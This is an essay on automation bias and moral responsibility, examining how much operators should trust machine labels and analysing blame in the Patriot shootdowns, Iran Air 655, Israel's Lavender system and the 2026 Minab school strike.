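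The two kinds of mistake may also do unequal harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that a community health worker who rejects a chatbot's correct answer relies on her training and supervisors instead, but one who accepts a wrong answer may give a patient the wrong dose. Some extra distrust is therefore worth tolerating to avoid the second mistake.

The same argument applies to a drone operator who doubts a "military vehicle" label and holds fire, at least when the vehicle poses no immediate threat, but not to one who doubts a warning that a vehicle is civilian. A Patriot crew that dismisses a genuine missile alarm may die, along with the people it was protecting. Teaching operators that machines can't be trusted would make all of them more likely to dismiss what the machine reports, although only the first can do so at little risk.

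### What an institution can expect

An institution that only warns its operators that the system can fail has little reason to expect them to catch the system's errors. If it also explains automation bias, it can expect them to accept fewer wrong recommendations, at least for a while. But based on Skitka's figures, it should still plan for them to accept perhaps four in ten, and it shouldn't expect them to get better at noticing what the system misses.

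Training operators with staged software failures justifies expecting more of them. An operator who has recently seen the software mislabel civilian cars in a simulator can be expected to examine the next label carefully, if there is time and the video is good enough. The same operator may do no better than an untrained one when the software fails in a way the simulator never showed. Until someone measures how long the effect lasts, the institution would be unwise to assume that one exercise is enough for a whole career.

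Holding operators accountable for accuracy may help if supervisors also review ordinary approvals, including those that turned out well, so that operators expect to be asked how they decided. An institution that adds explanations to the screen should expect its operators to accept the machine's recommendations more often, but it would need separate evidence to claim that they also catch more of its mistakes.

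## When is following a wrong recommendation no fault at all?

Operators need an excuse only if they have committed a fault, and aggravation can only make an existing fault worse. So before asking whether automation bias counts for or against the drone operator, we need to know whether approving the attack was a fault. Careful people who rely on good information are sometimes mistaken, even when lives depend on it.

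The operator has the best claim to be without fault if their trust in the label matched the software's reliability in that situation and no accessible evidence contradicted the label. These conditions are connected, because evidence against a label lowers the trust it deserves. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the reduction.

### How much trust the label deserves

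Under Bayes' rule, the probability that a vehicle labelled military is military depends on how much more often the software gives that label to military vehicles than to civilian ones, and on how common military vehicles are in the area. If nearly all the vehicles are civilian, even a small error rate produces many wrong labels.

Suppose an area contains 10,000 vehicles, half of them military, and the software gives the label "military" to 95 per cent of the military vehicles and 5 per cent of the civilian ones. It will label 4,750 military vehicles and 250 civilian ones, so a labelled vehicle has a 95 per cent chance of being military.

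Now suppose that 2 per cent of military vehicles have luggage on the roof, compared with 60 per cent of civilian ones. Among the labelled vehicles, 95 military and 150 civilian ones have luggage. A labelled vehicle with luggage therefore has a 95 in 245 chance of being military, or about 39 per cent. If one vehicle in ten is military, both probabilities are lower.

| Military vehicles in the area | Probability that a labelled vehicle is military | The same, if it has luggage on the roof |
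|---|---|---|
| Half | 95% | 39% |
| One in ten | 68% | 7% |

The calculation is shorter with odds, which are the probability that the vehicle is military divided by the probability that it is civilian:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (0.95 / 0.05) × (0.02 / 0.60).

The label multiplies the odds by 19 and the luggage divides them by 30, so the luggage is the stronger evidence.

People often overlook how common a condition is when they interpret a test for it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80 per cent of cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy women. If 1 per cent of the women screened have cancer, only about 7 per cent of those who test positive have it, yet even physicians mistake the detection rate for the probability of cancer. Likewise, an operator who hears that the software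 is "95 per cent accurate" could be 95 per cent sure of every label in an area where only 68 per cent of the labels would be right.

*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) describes trust calibration as a process in which people adjust their expectations of a machine's reliability. In the example, an operator who moves from a front line to a mostly civilian district should adjust again and trust the "military" label less, although the software is the same. Trust should also depend on which label the software displays. If one vehicle in ten is military, the "civilian" label is right more than 99 per cent of the time.

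These figures assume that the software is equally likely to mislabel a vehicle of a given type whether or not it carries luggage. This may be false. If the software mistakes luggage for a mounted weapon, all 250 mislabelled cars might have luggage, and the 39 per cent would fall to about 28. But if it has learned to recognise luggage, it might mislabel only 1 per cent of the civilian cars that carry it and make its other mistakes on cars without it. The figure would then rise to 76 per cent. An operator who thinks the software must have taken the luggage into account could therefore be right, but would need some reason to believe it.

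Operators rarely know any of these numbers. The software's error rates come from tests and may not hold elsewhere. When Rosbach and colleagues applied their tumour-cell model to the images in their study, it was highly accurate on about half of them but made many errors on others, because some images came from different sources than its training data. The share of military vehicles on a road can change within hours, and probably no one has counted how many carry luggage. The enemy may also put luggage on military vehicles once it learns that operators look for it.

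Operators also cannot easily learn from experience how much to trust software if its mistakes tend to go in one direction. In Von Felten's study, 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients with the help of AI. When the researchers had trained the AI on data with too many cases of dengue fever, participants had more trouble judging when to rely on it. A drone operator might have similar trouble with software trained on data with too many military vehicles.

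Calibrated trust doesn't require exact figures, though it would be unfair to blame an operator for failing to do a calculation without them. An operator can know that most vehicles in a town are civilian and that luggage is much more common on family cars than on military vehicles. That is enough to see that the label alone isn't conclusive.

### Evidence within reach

Jovchevski and colleagues consider three meanings of "accessible evidence": evidence that the person perceives, evidence that procedures make available, and evidence from which the person could infer that the machine is wrong. They choose the third, assuming a person who has the expertise the role requires and makes an "optimal cognitive effort". They exclude evidence that is unreasonably difficult to obtain.

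By this standard, luggage on an open video feed is accessible even if the operator never notices it. Luggage that appears only in an archived recording is inaccessible if finding the recording takes ten minutes and the request to fire expires in 30 seconds. An analyst who has an hour to approve the same target might have to look for the recording. Coco's definition of automation bias similarly includes information that "could be available if properly searched for". Operators therefore can't make evidence inaccessible by choosing not to look.

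"Optimal" effort, taken literally, is a demanding standard. Nobody concentrates as well as they can for a whole ten-hour shift, and missing a faint clue in the ninth hour need not be a fault. The exception for unreasonable burdens suggests a milder standard, based on what a person in the role could recognise with reasonable effort.

The standard also depends on the role, not on the individual operator's abilities. If the job requires telling luggage from military equipment, the luggage is accessible evidence even for an operator without that training. This operator falls short of what the role requires but may have had no fair chance to meet it. That is better described as an excused fault than as no fault, and whoever assigned an untrained person to the post may deserve some of the blame.

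An operator can also be careless when there was nothing to find. Suppose the operator never opens a video feed that would have shown a plain vehicle with no sign of being civilian. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call this automation bias, since no accessible evidence contradicted the label. Looking would not have saved anyone, but the operator didn't know that and would have approved the attack just as readily if the luggage had been there. An operator is entirely without fault only if they also made the checks the job required or had a good reason to skip them.

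### Too little time to check

Jovchevski and colleagues also don't count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias. They apply this to Lavender, Israeli software that listed potential targets in Gaza. Analysts reportedly often approved these targets within seconds. If the analysts didn't have enough time to verify the targets, they argue, the resulting wrongful killings were due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the software, not automation bias.

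Coco, by contrast, lists workload among the causes of the bias, which he says is more common when people have to do manual tasks while monitoring a machine. The two views are compatible if workload has different effects at different levels. A busy operator who could still check may be more tempted to rely on the label. With enough extra work, the operator can't check at all, so evidence that was accessible no longer is. But there is no sharp line between the two cases, and a commander who sets the pace has an interest in calling it reasonable.

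Even an impossible workload doesn't make every approval faultless. An analyst who has 20 seconds per target may be unable to check it, but can usually still decline to approve it. Unlike an operator who has looked at the video and honestly missed something, the analyst knows that nobody has checked the target. Approving it is faultless only if the system's label alone is reliable enough to justify an attack. If it isn't, the lack of time is a reason to withhold approval. An analyst whose superiors would punish any refusal may be excused by duress, but not by a justified belief about the target.

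### Deferring when unsure

In strong automation bias, people follow the machine after attending to evidence against it. Jovchevski and colleagues credit an anonymous reviewer with the objection that some of these people may be deferring rationally. When the pathologists in Rosbach's experiment gave up correct estimates for the AI's wrong ones, they may have been unsure of themselves and had reason to think that the AI was better, and relying on a better judge is not a bias. According to the objection, finding real bias would require finding people who are confident that the machine is wrong and follow it anyway, and it is doubtful that there are any.

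Some evidence supports the objection. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a later analysis of the same experiment, found that pathologists who were less confident in their unaided estimates relied more on the AI, though the effect was small. On average, participants moved about halfway from their own estimate towards the AI's. According to research the paper cites, moving halfway is generally a rational response to well-intentioned advice, if the advice is independent of one's own estimate.

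But people also follow machines against their own fairly confident judgments. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), in which participants saw a stranger's record and then decided whether to cooperate with that person. Among those who had judged the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, only 6 per cent cooperated without advice, while 44 per cent did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

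Their main reply is that self-confidence does not determine whether trust is calibrated. Low confidence may explain why someone relies too much on a system, but it doesn't make the system more reliable. They add that we learn from outcomes whether trust was calibrated, once we separate out other influences such as time pressure.

They also describe a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant with an irregular income creditworthy. An AI system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data include too few people with irregular incomes, but defers to it because it has generally been accurate. They argue that if the decision turns out to be wrong, we can call it biased however unsure the officer was.

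The loan officer example does show that being unsure is not enough to make deference rational. But the outcome does not strengthen the case against him. He had good reason to doubt the system for this applicant before he decided, and he would have had the same reason if the applicant had later defaulted.

### Why the outcome can't decide

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) distinguishes two ways of judging reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts advice that turns out correct and rejects advice that turns out wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person follows the machine when, and only when, it can be expected to do better than they would.

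Outcome grading is a poor guide to blame, though it is still used, for instance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Suppose two drone operators see the same label on vehicles that look the same, make the same checks and approve the attacks. One vehicle is military and the other is civilian. Under outcome grading, one operator's reliance was appropriate and the other's was not, although neither could have known which vehicle was which. Fok makes the same point with two identical loan applications, only one of which ends in default. In another of Fok's examples, an unsure person who is right 60 per cent of the time follows an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. If the AI is wrong this time, the person's reliance is inappropriate under outcome grading.

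Outcome grading can also make it seem that people rely on a machine too much when they would do better to rely on it more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants accepted more than half of the wrong advice, which outcome grading counts as over-reliance. Yet their decisions to accept or override the AI were right in only 62 to 67 per cent of trials, depending on the display. If they had always accepted its advice, they would have been right in 75 per cent.

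Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer an alternative that does not depend on how a single case turns out. They compare a person with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information, and consider only cases where the person's own judgment differs from the AI's. Suppose an operator and the software disagree about 100 vehicles, and the ideal decision-maker would side with the software on 60 of them. An operator who sides with it on 80 relies on it too much. An operator who sides with it on 60, but not the same 60, trusts it the right amount overall but is bad at judging when to follow it.

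Their framework measures performance, however, and falling short of an ideal reasoner is not always a fault. To judge blame, it is fairer to compare the operator with a careful person who has the same training, information and time. Past outcomes still matter because they are evidence of the software's reliability. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that a person may reasonably go on trusting a system after an isolated error, but not after repeated errors.

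Self-confidence also matters more in this comparison than their reply allows. If the video is blurred, the operator may not be sure that the shape on the roof is luggage. Suppose shapes like it appear on 20 per cent of military vehicles and 60 per cent of civilian ones. In the area where half the vehicles are military, the probability that this one is military falls only from 95 to about 86 per cent. An operator who is rightly unsure about the shape is therefore still right to believe that the label is probably correct.

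But an operator can believe the label and still not be justified in firing. Suppose that killing the people in a civilian car is *k* times as bad as letting a military vehicle go. Approving the attack then does less expected harm than holding fire only if the probability that the vehicle is military is greater than *k* / (*k* + 1). If *k* is nine, the threshold is 90 per cent. The label alone makes the probability 95 per cent, which is high enough, but the blurred shape brings it below the threshold. Nobody can give *k* an exact value, though it would be lower if the vehicle were about to attack someone, and some people would reject weighing lives in this way. Still, a drone operator who is unsure can often hold fire and keep watching, whereas the pathologists had to give an estimate however unsure they were.

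## Who was blamed after real shootdowns and strikes?

Whether the drone operator is at fault depends on what the screen showed, what other evidence the operator could check and how much time they had. After real attacks, the public learns these things late, if at all, and usually from the armed force that made the mistake. Writers on automation bias therefore tend to return to the same few cases, not all of which turn out to involve the bias. An American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, American Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and Israel used Lavender to find targets in Gaza. The most recent case is the American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

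### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, two days after the invasion of Iraq began, a Patriot battery in Kuwait misclassified a British Tornado returning from a mission as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Coco, citing the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary of May 2004, reports that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and could have overridden the machine. They fired, killing both airmen.

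The Ministry's summary lists several causes. The Patriot's software identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight path, using criteria broad enough to cover models from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The descending Tornado met those criteria. Its transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, did not respond to the battery's signal, probably because of a fault. The battery was also still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so the crew knew less about the surrounding air traffic than they should have.

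The crew could see little that contradicted the classification. According to the summary, if they had held their fire for a few more seconds, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they didn't know that, and a real missile might have killed them while they waited.

Coco notes that people often cite the incident as an example of automation bias, but it is an uncertain example at best, because the bias requires accessible evidence that the machine was wrong. A crew with the right training might have recognised that the object was not behaving like any missile Iraq was likely to fire. But this crew had trained on generic threats, not on Iraqi ones or false alarms, and had learned to react quickly and trust the system. Like an untrained drone operator, the crew has at least a partial excuse, and much of the blame shifts to the army.

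On 2 April 2003, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes that the commander ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. By his account, the crew believed a false track, but the launch itself came from a misunderstanding about what the system would do next, a mistake people can make without trusting a machine too much.

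The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a January 2005 report. It counted nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition aircraft flights during the main phase of the war. If the Patriot had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, about four of its 13 missile warnings, or nearly a third, would have been false.

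The Board criticised the Patriot's largely automatic operation and recommended giving its crews more control. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, similarly argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the army had handed tasks to the machine without considering how this would affect the people supervising it, and had not trained them well enough for that job. These reviews put most of the responsibility on the system's design, training and procedures. No public record shows that the army prosecuted either crew.

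### Iran Air 655

Coco asks whether the Patriot crew would have been criminally responsible if they had shot down a civilian aircraft. An American crew had shot one down 15 years earlier, but not because they trusted a machine that was wrong.

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the computerised Aegis air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them, but Aegis had tracked the aircraft climbing, and the airliner was transmitting a civilian transponder code.

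Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, compared the ship's recorded data with the crew's accounts. The data were correct and contradicted what several crew members remembered. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its officers had been told to expect an air attack. Fogarty's team concluded that under this stress, crew members had unconsciously fitted the information to the attack they expected, a mistake the team called "scenario fulfillment".

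However, the Aegis display did not make it clear whether the aircraft was climbing. It showed altitude as a number, so a crew member had to compare successive readings to tell. The ship had also picked up a real military transponder code, probably from another aircraft at the airfield the airliner had taken off from, and the crew wrongly attributed it to the airliner.

The Vincennes crew seem to have misread the machine's altitude readings, much as students in the spacecraft experiment opened the right readings and failed to take them in. This was not automation bias, since the crew would have done better to follow the readings. It was not quite algorithm aversion either, since nothing suggests that they examined the readings and decided to distrust them. In both cases, people saw what they expected to see, but on the Vincennes the expectation came from intelligence and the battle rather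 than from an automated aid.

The US government did not punish anyone. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, later received the Legion of Merit for his service in command, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability. This case does not support the view that trusting a machine deserves special leniency, because the crew was treated just as leniently for misreading a machine that was correct.

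### Lavender

The Patriot and Aegis crews had minutes at most to decide, and could blame the enemy or the situation for the hurry. But the analysts who worked with Lavender reportedly hurried because of how their own army organised the work.

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and contributed nothing beyond a stamp of approval. The officers said the main check was whether the target was male, because the armed groups had few if any women. They also said the military checked a sample of several hundred names before it approved the system for wide use, and found that about one in ten was wrong.

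The Israeli military disputed this. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It also said that analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful, and that a human commander made the final decision. The dispute is therefore more about practice than rules, because analysts could follow a requirement to verify every target and still spend only 20 seconds on each. No independent inquiry has publicly established how many did.

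Jovchevski and colleagues call what the officers describe misuse rather than automation bias, because the analysts had no time to check. The one-in-ten error rate also supports them, for a different reason. If the officers' account is true, the commanders approved the list knowing that a tenth of the names were wrong, so they did not overestimate the system. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The commanders may have trusted the system exactly as much as its accuracy warranted and accepted the deaths its errors would cause.

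The argument is less convincing when applied to individual analysts. Someone who has approved dozens of names a day for weeks may keep approving them out of habit when the pace slows and a file deserves a longer look. That analyst would show automation bias even though the original pressure came from above. An analyst who knew the check was worthless and approved the names anyway is a different case, because that analyst had stopped caring whether the machine was right rather than trusting it. The reporting doesn't show how many analysts were of each kind, and no public record shows that Israel has punished anyone for approving a wrong name.

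### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a London-based group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Other counts reach about 175 dead. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and had started phoning parents to ask them to collect their children early.

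The school was next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and its building had once been part of that base. According to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a wall separating the two appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

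These last details come from the fullest account of the strike so far, a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*. It draws on officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They all spoke anonymously, and the Pentagon has not published its findings, so outsiders cannot check much of what they said.

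The military's target data still described the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Human Rights Watch (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. In a letter of 24 July, Senator Kaine's office (2026) said that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the data.

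In 2019, an intelligence analyst recorded that the site had changed, but in a digital tool that was not connected to the main target database. Staff reviewed the site several more times over the following years without correcting the database, according to a letter from a group of senators that cites press reports (Senator Schiff's office, 2026).

The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall had stood for at least two years and the play markings were already visible on commercial images. The imagery's age would then explain less about the strike than it seems to, because someone who looked closely at a 2019 image, without a label saying what it showed, might well have seen a school.

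### Humans or AI

Soon after the strike, critics suggested that artificial intelligence had chosen the school. On 18 March, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, most of them unnamed. They instead blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite images to build target lists years in advance, who had either missed the changes at the site or failed to record them in the right place. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have turned up the school.

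Officials cited by Bloomberg later put more of the responsibility on the use of software, saying that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on the AI in Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff find targets, rank them and plan attacks. Someone entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and the system recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. With Maven, work on target lists took several minutes instead of hours.

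According to the same officials, some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. They could not explain where this expectation came from. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for data quality, but said that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract terms.

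The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Humans made the original error by leaving a school on a list of military sites, long before anyone put that list into Maven. Reliance on Maven might still explain why nobody caught the error in the weeks before the attack. Albergotti's article itself quotes Jack Shanahan, the founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, who warned that people might rely too much on machine output and cut human review short.

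A later change to Maven makes the officials' story more plausible. According to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir added a function after the strike that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. It has reportedly caught some anomalies already. If Maven lacked this function before the strike, staff who counted on it to catch such inconsistencies were probably relying on a check that did not exist.

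That would differ from the kind of trust psychologists have mostly studied. The pilots and students in the experiments had an aid that usually did its job well but sometimes failed. The staff at Centcom may have trusted Maven to do a job that nobody had given it. Even a long record of finding and ranking targets well is no reason to think that a system also checks whether the data are current.

### Was it automation bias?

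If no warning appeared in Maven and the staff therefore assumed that the data were current, they made an omission error. Whether it was also automation bias depends on what other information they could have found. Anyone who worked only with the main database may not have been able to see the analyst's 2019 note. But current satellite images and the school's website were available. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, mention archived copies of the website that show the school next to the Guard's compound.

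Reviewers also had more time than the Patriot crew. The school was a fixed building on a list that the military had compiled over years. Albergotti's sources describe a final human review 24 to 48 hours before a strike, in which reviewers who notice something odd can ask for a computer to compare old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab. Without that comparison, the sources said, reviewers with only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

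Nobody has said publicly how many reviewers there were, so it is unclear how much time each had per target. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One person reviewing 1,000 targets over 48 hours without sleep would have less than three minutes for each, while 100 people sharing the work would have nearly five hours for each. The officials said that the order for an overwhelming first assault had shortened the time for finalising targets.

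Staff who specialise in protecting civilians might have found the school, but none of them reviewed the Minab site before the strike, partly because of staff cuts and partly because commanders chose not to involve them. Bloomberg's sources say Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90 per cent, and that Centcom's had gone from ten people to one. Reviews by these teams were routine but not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

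The senators' letter also refers to reports that people ignored system warnings that the target intelligence was dated, for "expediency". Harici, a Turkish news site that summarises other outlets' reporting, describes two databases, an old one that depends on manual entry and an AI-supported replacement that was years behind schedule. It reports that both indicated that the information needed updating before use.

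The people who ignored warnings that the data were old may not have been the people who relied on the software to warn them, since it is hard to see how anyone could have done both. The databases may have carried a warning that Maven did not pass on, so that only one group saw it. Or nearly every entry on a list of old targets may have carried the same warning, and staff could have stopped noticing it. These are guesses until the Pentagon publishes its report. They matter for the verdict because automation bias could explain the conduct of some of the people involved and not of others.

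| Role | What they reportedly did | Was it automation bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts who maintained the target data | Reviewed the site several times without correcting the database | Probably not, since the known failures at this stage were human ones |
| Centcom staff who prepared targets | Expected Maven to flag stale intelligence | Yes, if they had a reasonable chance to check the data themselves |
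| Staff who saw warnings about old data | Ignored them to save time | Only if they trusted Maven's recommendation over the warnings |
| Commanders who approved the strike | Not public | Impossible to say |

The staff who allegedly saw the warnings are the hardest to classify. If they assumed Maven had accounted for the age of the data, they showed strong automation bias. If they just wanted to finish the list in time, they went ahead knowing the data might be wrong, and trust in the machine had little to do with it. Most people would judge that more harshly than a sincere belief that the software had checked.

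The officials attributed the strike to many small decisions rather than one catastrophic one. This is probably true, but it is convenient for everyone involved, because each person can point to a check that someone else should have made, or to the software, which is especially easy to blame because nobody can discipline it.

### Investigations and consequences

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to officials cited by Bloomberg. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that an ongoing military investigation had reached the same preliminary finding. President Donald Trump had suggested that Iran was to blame, and in June he still said of the missile, "I don't think it was us."

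Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March, and Fox News reported that a senior officer from outside Centcom would lead it. An outsider is preferable because Centcom carried out the strike, but Centcom made the appointment itself. In research reported by Just Security, a law and policy journal, interviewees said that senior commanders' attitudes influence what military investigators look into. Investigators may be more comfortable examining reliance on Maven than the order to hit more than 1,000 targets in a day.

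Investigators interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The investigators submitted their report in April, according to press reports cited by the senators. In May, Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the case was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. Satellite images show a wall between the school and the base, which makes this a weak explanation for the delay, although a school so close to a base is easier to mistake for part of it.

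A fact-finding mission on Iran that reports to the UN Human Rights Council went much further than any American official has in public. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd, Hindustan Times reports. The mission said that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". In March, Human Rights Watch had also refused to accept the school strike as "a blameless mistake".

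The mission's report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than the proof a criminal court would need. Its finding also concerns a state's conduct and doesn't establish which analyst, officer or commander was at fault, or what any of them knew. A state can fail to take feasible precautions because it gave its staff too little time and poor data, even if they all did a reasonable job with what they had.

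By mid-October, Pentagon officials planned to hold back their own report until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, which also relied on unnamed sources. Officially, the investigation was still going on. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft has a similar requirement.

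On 22 November, the Russian news site 72news.ru (2026), relaying The Atlantic, said the causes of the strike had still not been disclosed. The same day, Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) reported that Iran had begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries. Sputnik cites Press TV, and both outlets belong to governments with a clear interest in the case. The report does not establish that any court will hear it. No report published by that date names anyone the American military has disciplined over Minab.

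Past American strikes give little basis for predicting whether the military will punish anyone for a strike that kills civilians. In 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The Spokesman-Review's *Hegseth vows thorough probe of school strike that Trump blamed on Iran* reports that the military disciplined 16 people over the attack but found no war crime because the crew had not known what they were hitting. After an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians in 2021, the Pentagon punished nobody.

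According to General John Campbell, then the American commander in Afghanistan, the targeting system of the gunship at Kunduz at first pointed the crew to an empty field, so they looked for a building that matched the description they had been given and settled on the hospital. The system later pointed to the intended building, but the crew stayed with the one they had picked. They had good reason to distrust the coordinates after the first error, but their distrust helped to kill 42 people. The military disciplined members of that crew, while it is not known to have punished the Patriot crews, who trusted their machine. But the Vincennes crew, who misread correct data from their ship's system, also escaped punishment, so these cases do not show that the American military punishes distrust more severely than trust.

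## Does a common human limit excuse the operator?

Suppose the drone operator was at fault for approving the attack, because the luggage was visible on the video feed and a trained operator could have recognised it in the time available. The argument for excusing the operator is that people who work with reliable machines often miss the machines' errors, even when they are skilled and have been warned. It seems unfair to hold one operator to a standard that many people fail to meet.

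### A fair opportunity to avoid the wrong

The argument needs a principle that connects human limits with blame, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart offered one in a 1961 essay on negligence. He held that we should punish people only if they had the normal physical and mental capacities to obey the law and "a fair opportunity to exercise these capacities".

In *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, Brink and Nelkin (2013) apply the same idea to moral blame. On their account, a person is responsible for a wrong only if they could recognise it as wrong and act on that recognition, and if their situation gave them a fair chance to do so. This explains why it is unfair to convict people who did everything in their power to obey the law. An army would be unfair in the same way if it punished every operator who approved a wrong label, however carefully they had checked it.

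Automation bias seems to reduce both the operator's ability and their chance to avoid the wrong. The label leads them to expect a military vehicle, which makes the luggage harder to notice, and hours of correct labels give them little reason to look for it. If blame requires a fair opportunity to avoid the wrong, and the bias reduces that opportunity, then the bias should also reduce the blame.

Some philosophers question the principle. Hieronymi (2020), in *Fairness, Sanction, and Condemnation*, observes that people often say a sanction is fair only if there was an adequate opportunity to avoid it, but rarely ask why. Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, objects that Brink's version of the principle cannot explain why ignorance of wrongdoing matters. A similar problem arises with two drone operators who have the same skills and the same time to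 check a vehicle. One sincerely believes it is military, while the other suspects it is a civilian car and fires anyway. They had the same opportunity to avoid the wrong, but the one who suspected the truth is far more to blame.

So opportunity can't be the only measure of blame. But the argument for excuse relies only on the weaker claim that people who had no fair opportunity are not to blame.

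A bigger obstacle is that, for Brink and Nelkin, responsibility depends on whether a person had the relevant ability, not whether they used it. Otherwise nobody could be responsible for giving in to temptation. So an operator who could have noticed the luggage is not excused just because they didn't.

Writers disagree about how much ability a person needs to be responsible, and some require very little. The legal theorist Stephen Morse argues that addicts can resist their cravings, since they would do so with a gun to their heads. Brink and Nelkin reply that someone with agoraphobia might leave home only under an imminent threat of death, which hardly shows that they could leave on an ordinary day. They suggest that a responsible person is one who regularly recognises good reasons and acts on them, though they admit that "regularly" is vague. They also suggest judging ability by similar cases,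 for example judging whether someone could have overcome a fear by how they would act under similar fears.

An armed force could use a simulator to measure how often the same drone operator notices evidence like the luggage after hours of correct labels, when nothing else suggests a mistake. This would be a better test of what the operator could do unprompted than whether they would have spotted the luggage if a colleague had just said that the label was wrong, since nearly any operator would have spotted it then.

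People who would excuse the operator may think that the operator couldn't correct for an influence they were unaware of, that most competent people would have made the same mistake, or that the army gave the operator a job that humans do badly.

### An influence the operator cannot feel

Philosophers have discussed the argument from unawareness most fully in work on implicit bias, which Jovchevski and colleagues consider analogous to automation bias. An implicit bias is an automatic association between a social group and a negative trait that can affect a person's judgment without their noticing. For example, people have rated the same CV lower when it had a woman's name on it.

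The philosopher Jennifer Saul argued that people are not to blame for an implicit bias that they are completely unaware of and that comes solely from living in a sexist culture. She added that learning about the bias doesn't give them instant control over it, but they may be to blame if they then do nothing about it. By the same reasoning, an operator who has never heard of automation bias is not to blame for being influenced by it.

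In *Responsibility for Implicit Bias* (2012), Holroyd quotes Saul's argument and replies that it excuses too much. Unnoticed influences affect even our most careful decisions, so if we were responsible only for decisions whose influences we knew about, we would be responsible for very few. According to *Find the Gap* (2024), a paper on AI and responsibility, some philosophers conclude from such findings that humans may not be responsible agents at all. But that conclusion would equally excuse an observer with no machine who missed the luggage because their mind had wandered, so it gives the drone operator no special excuse.

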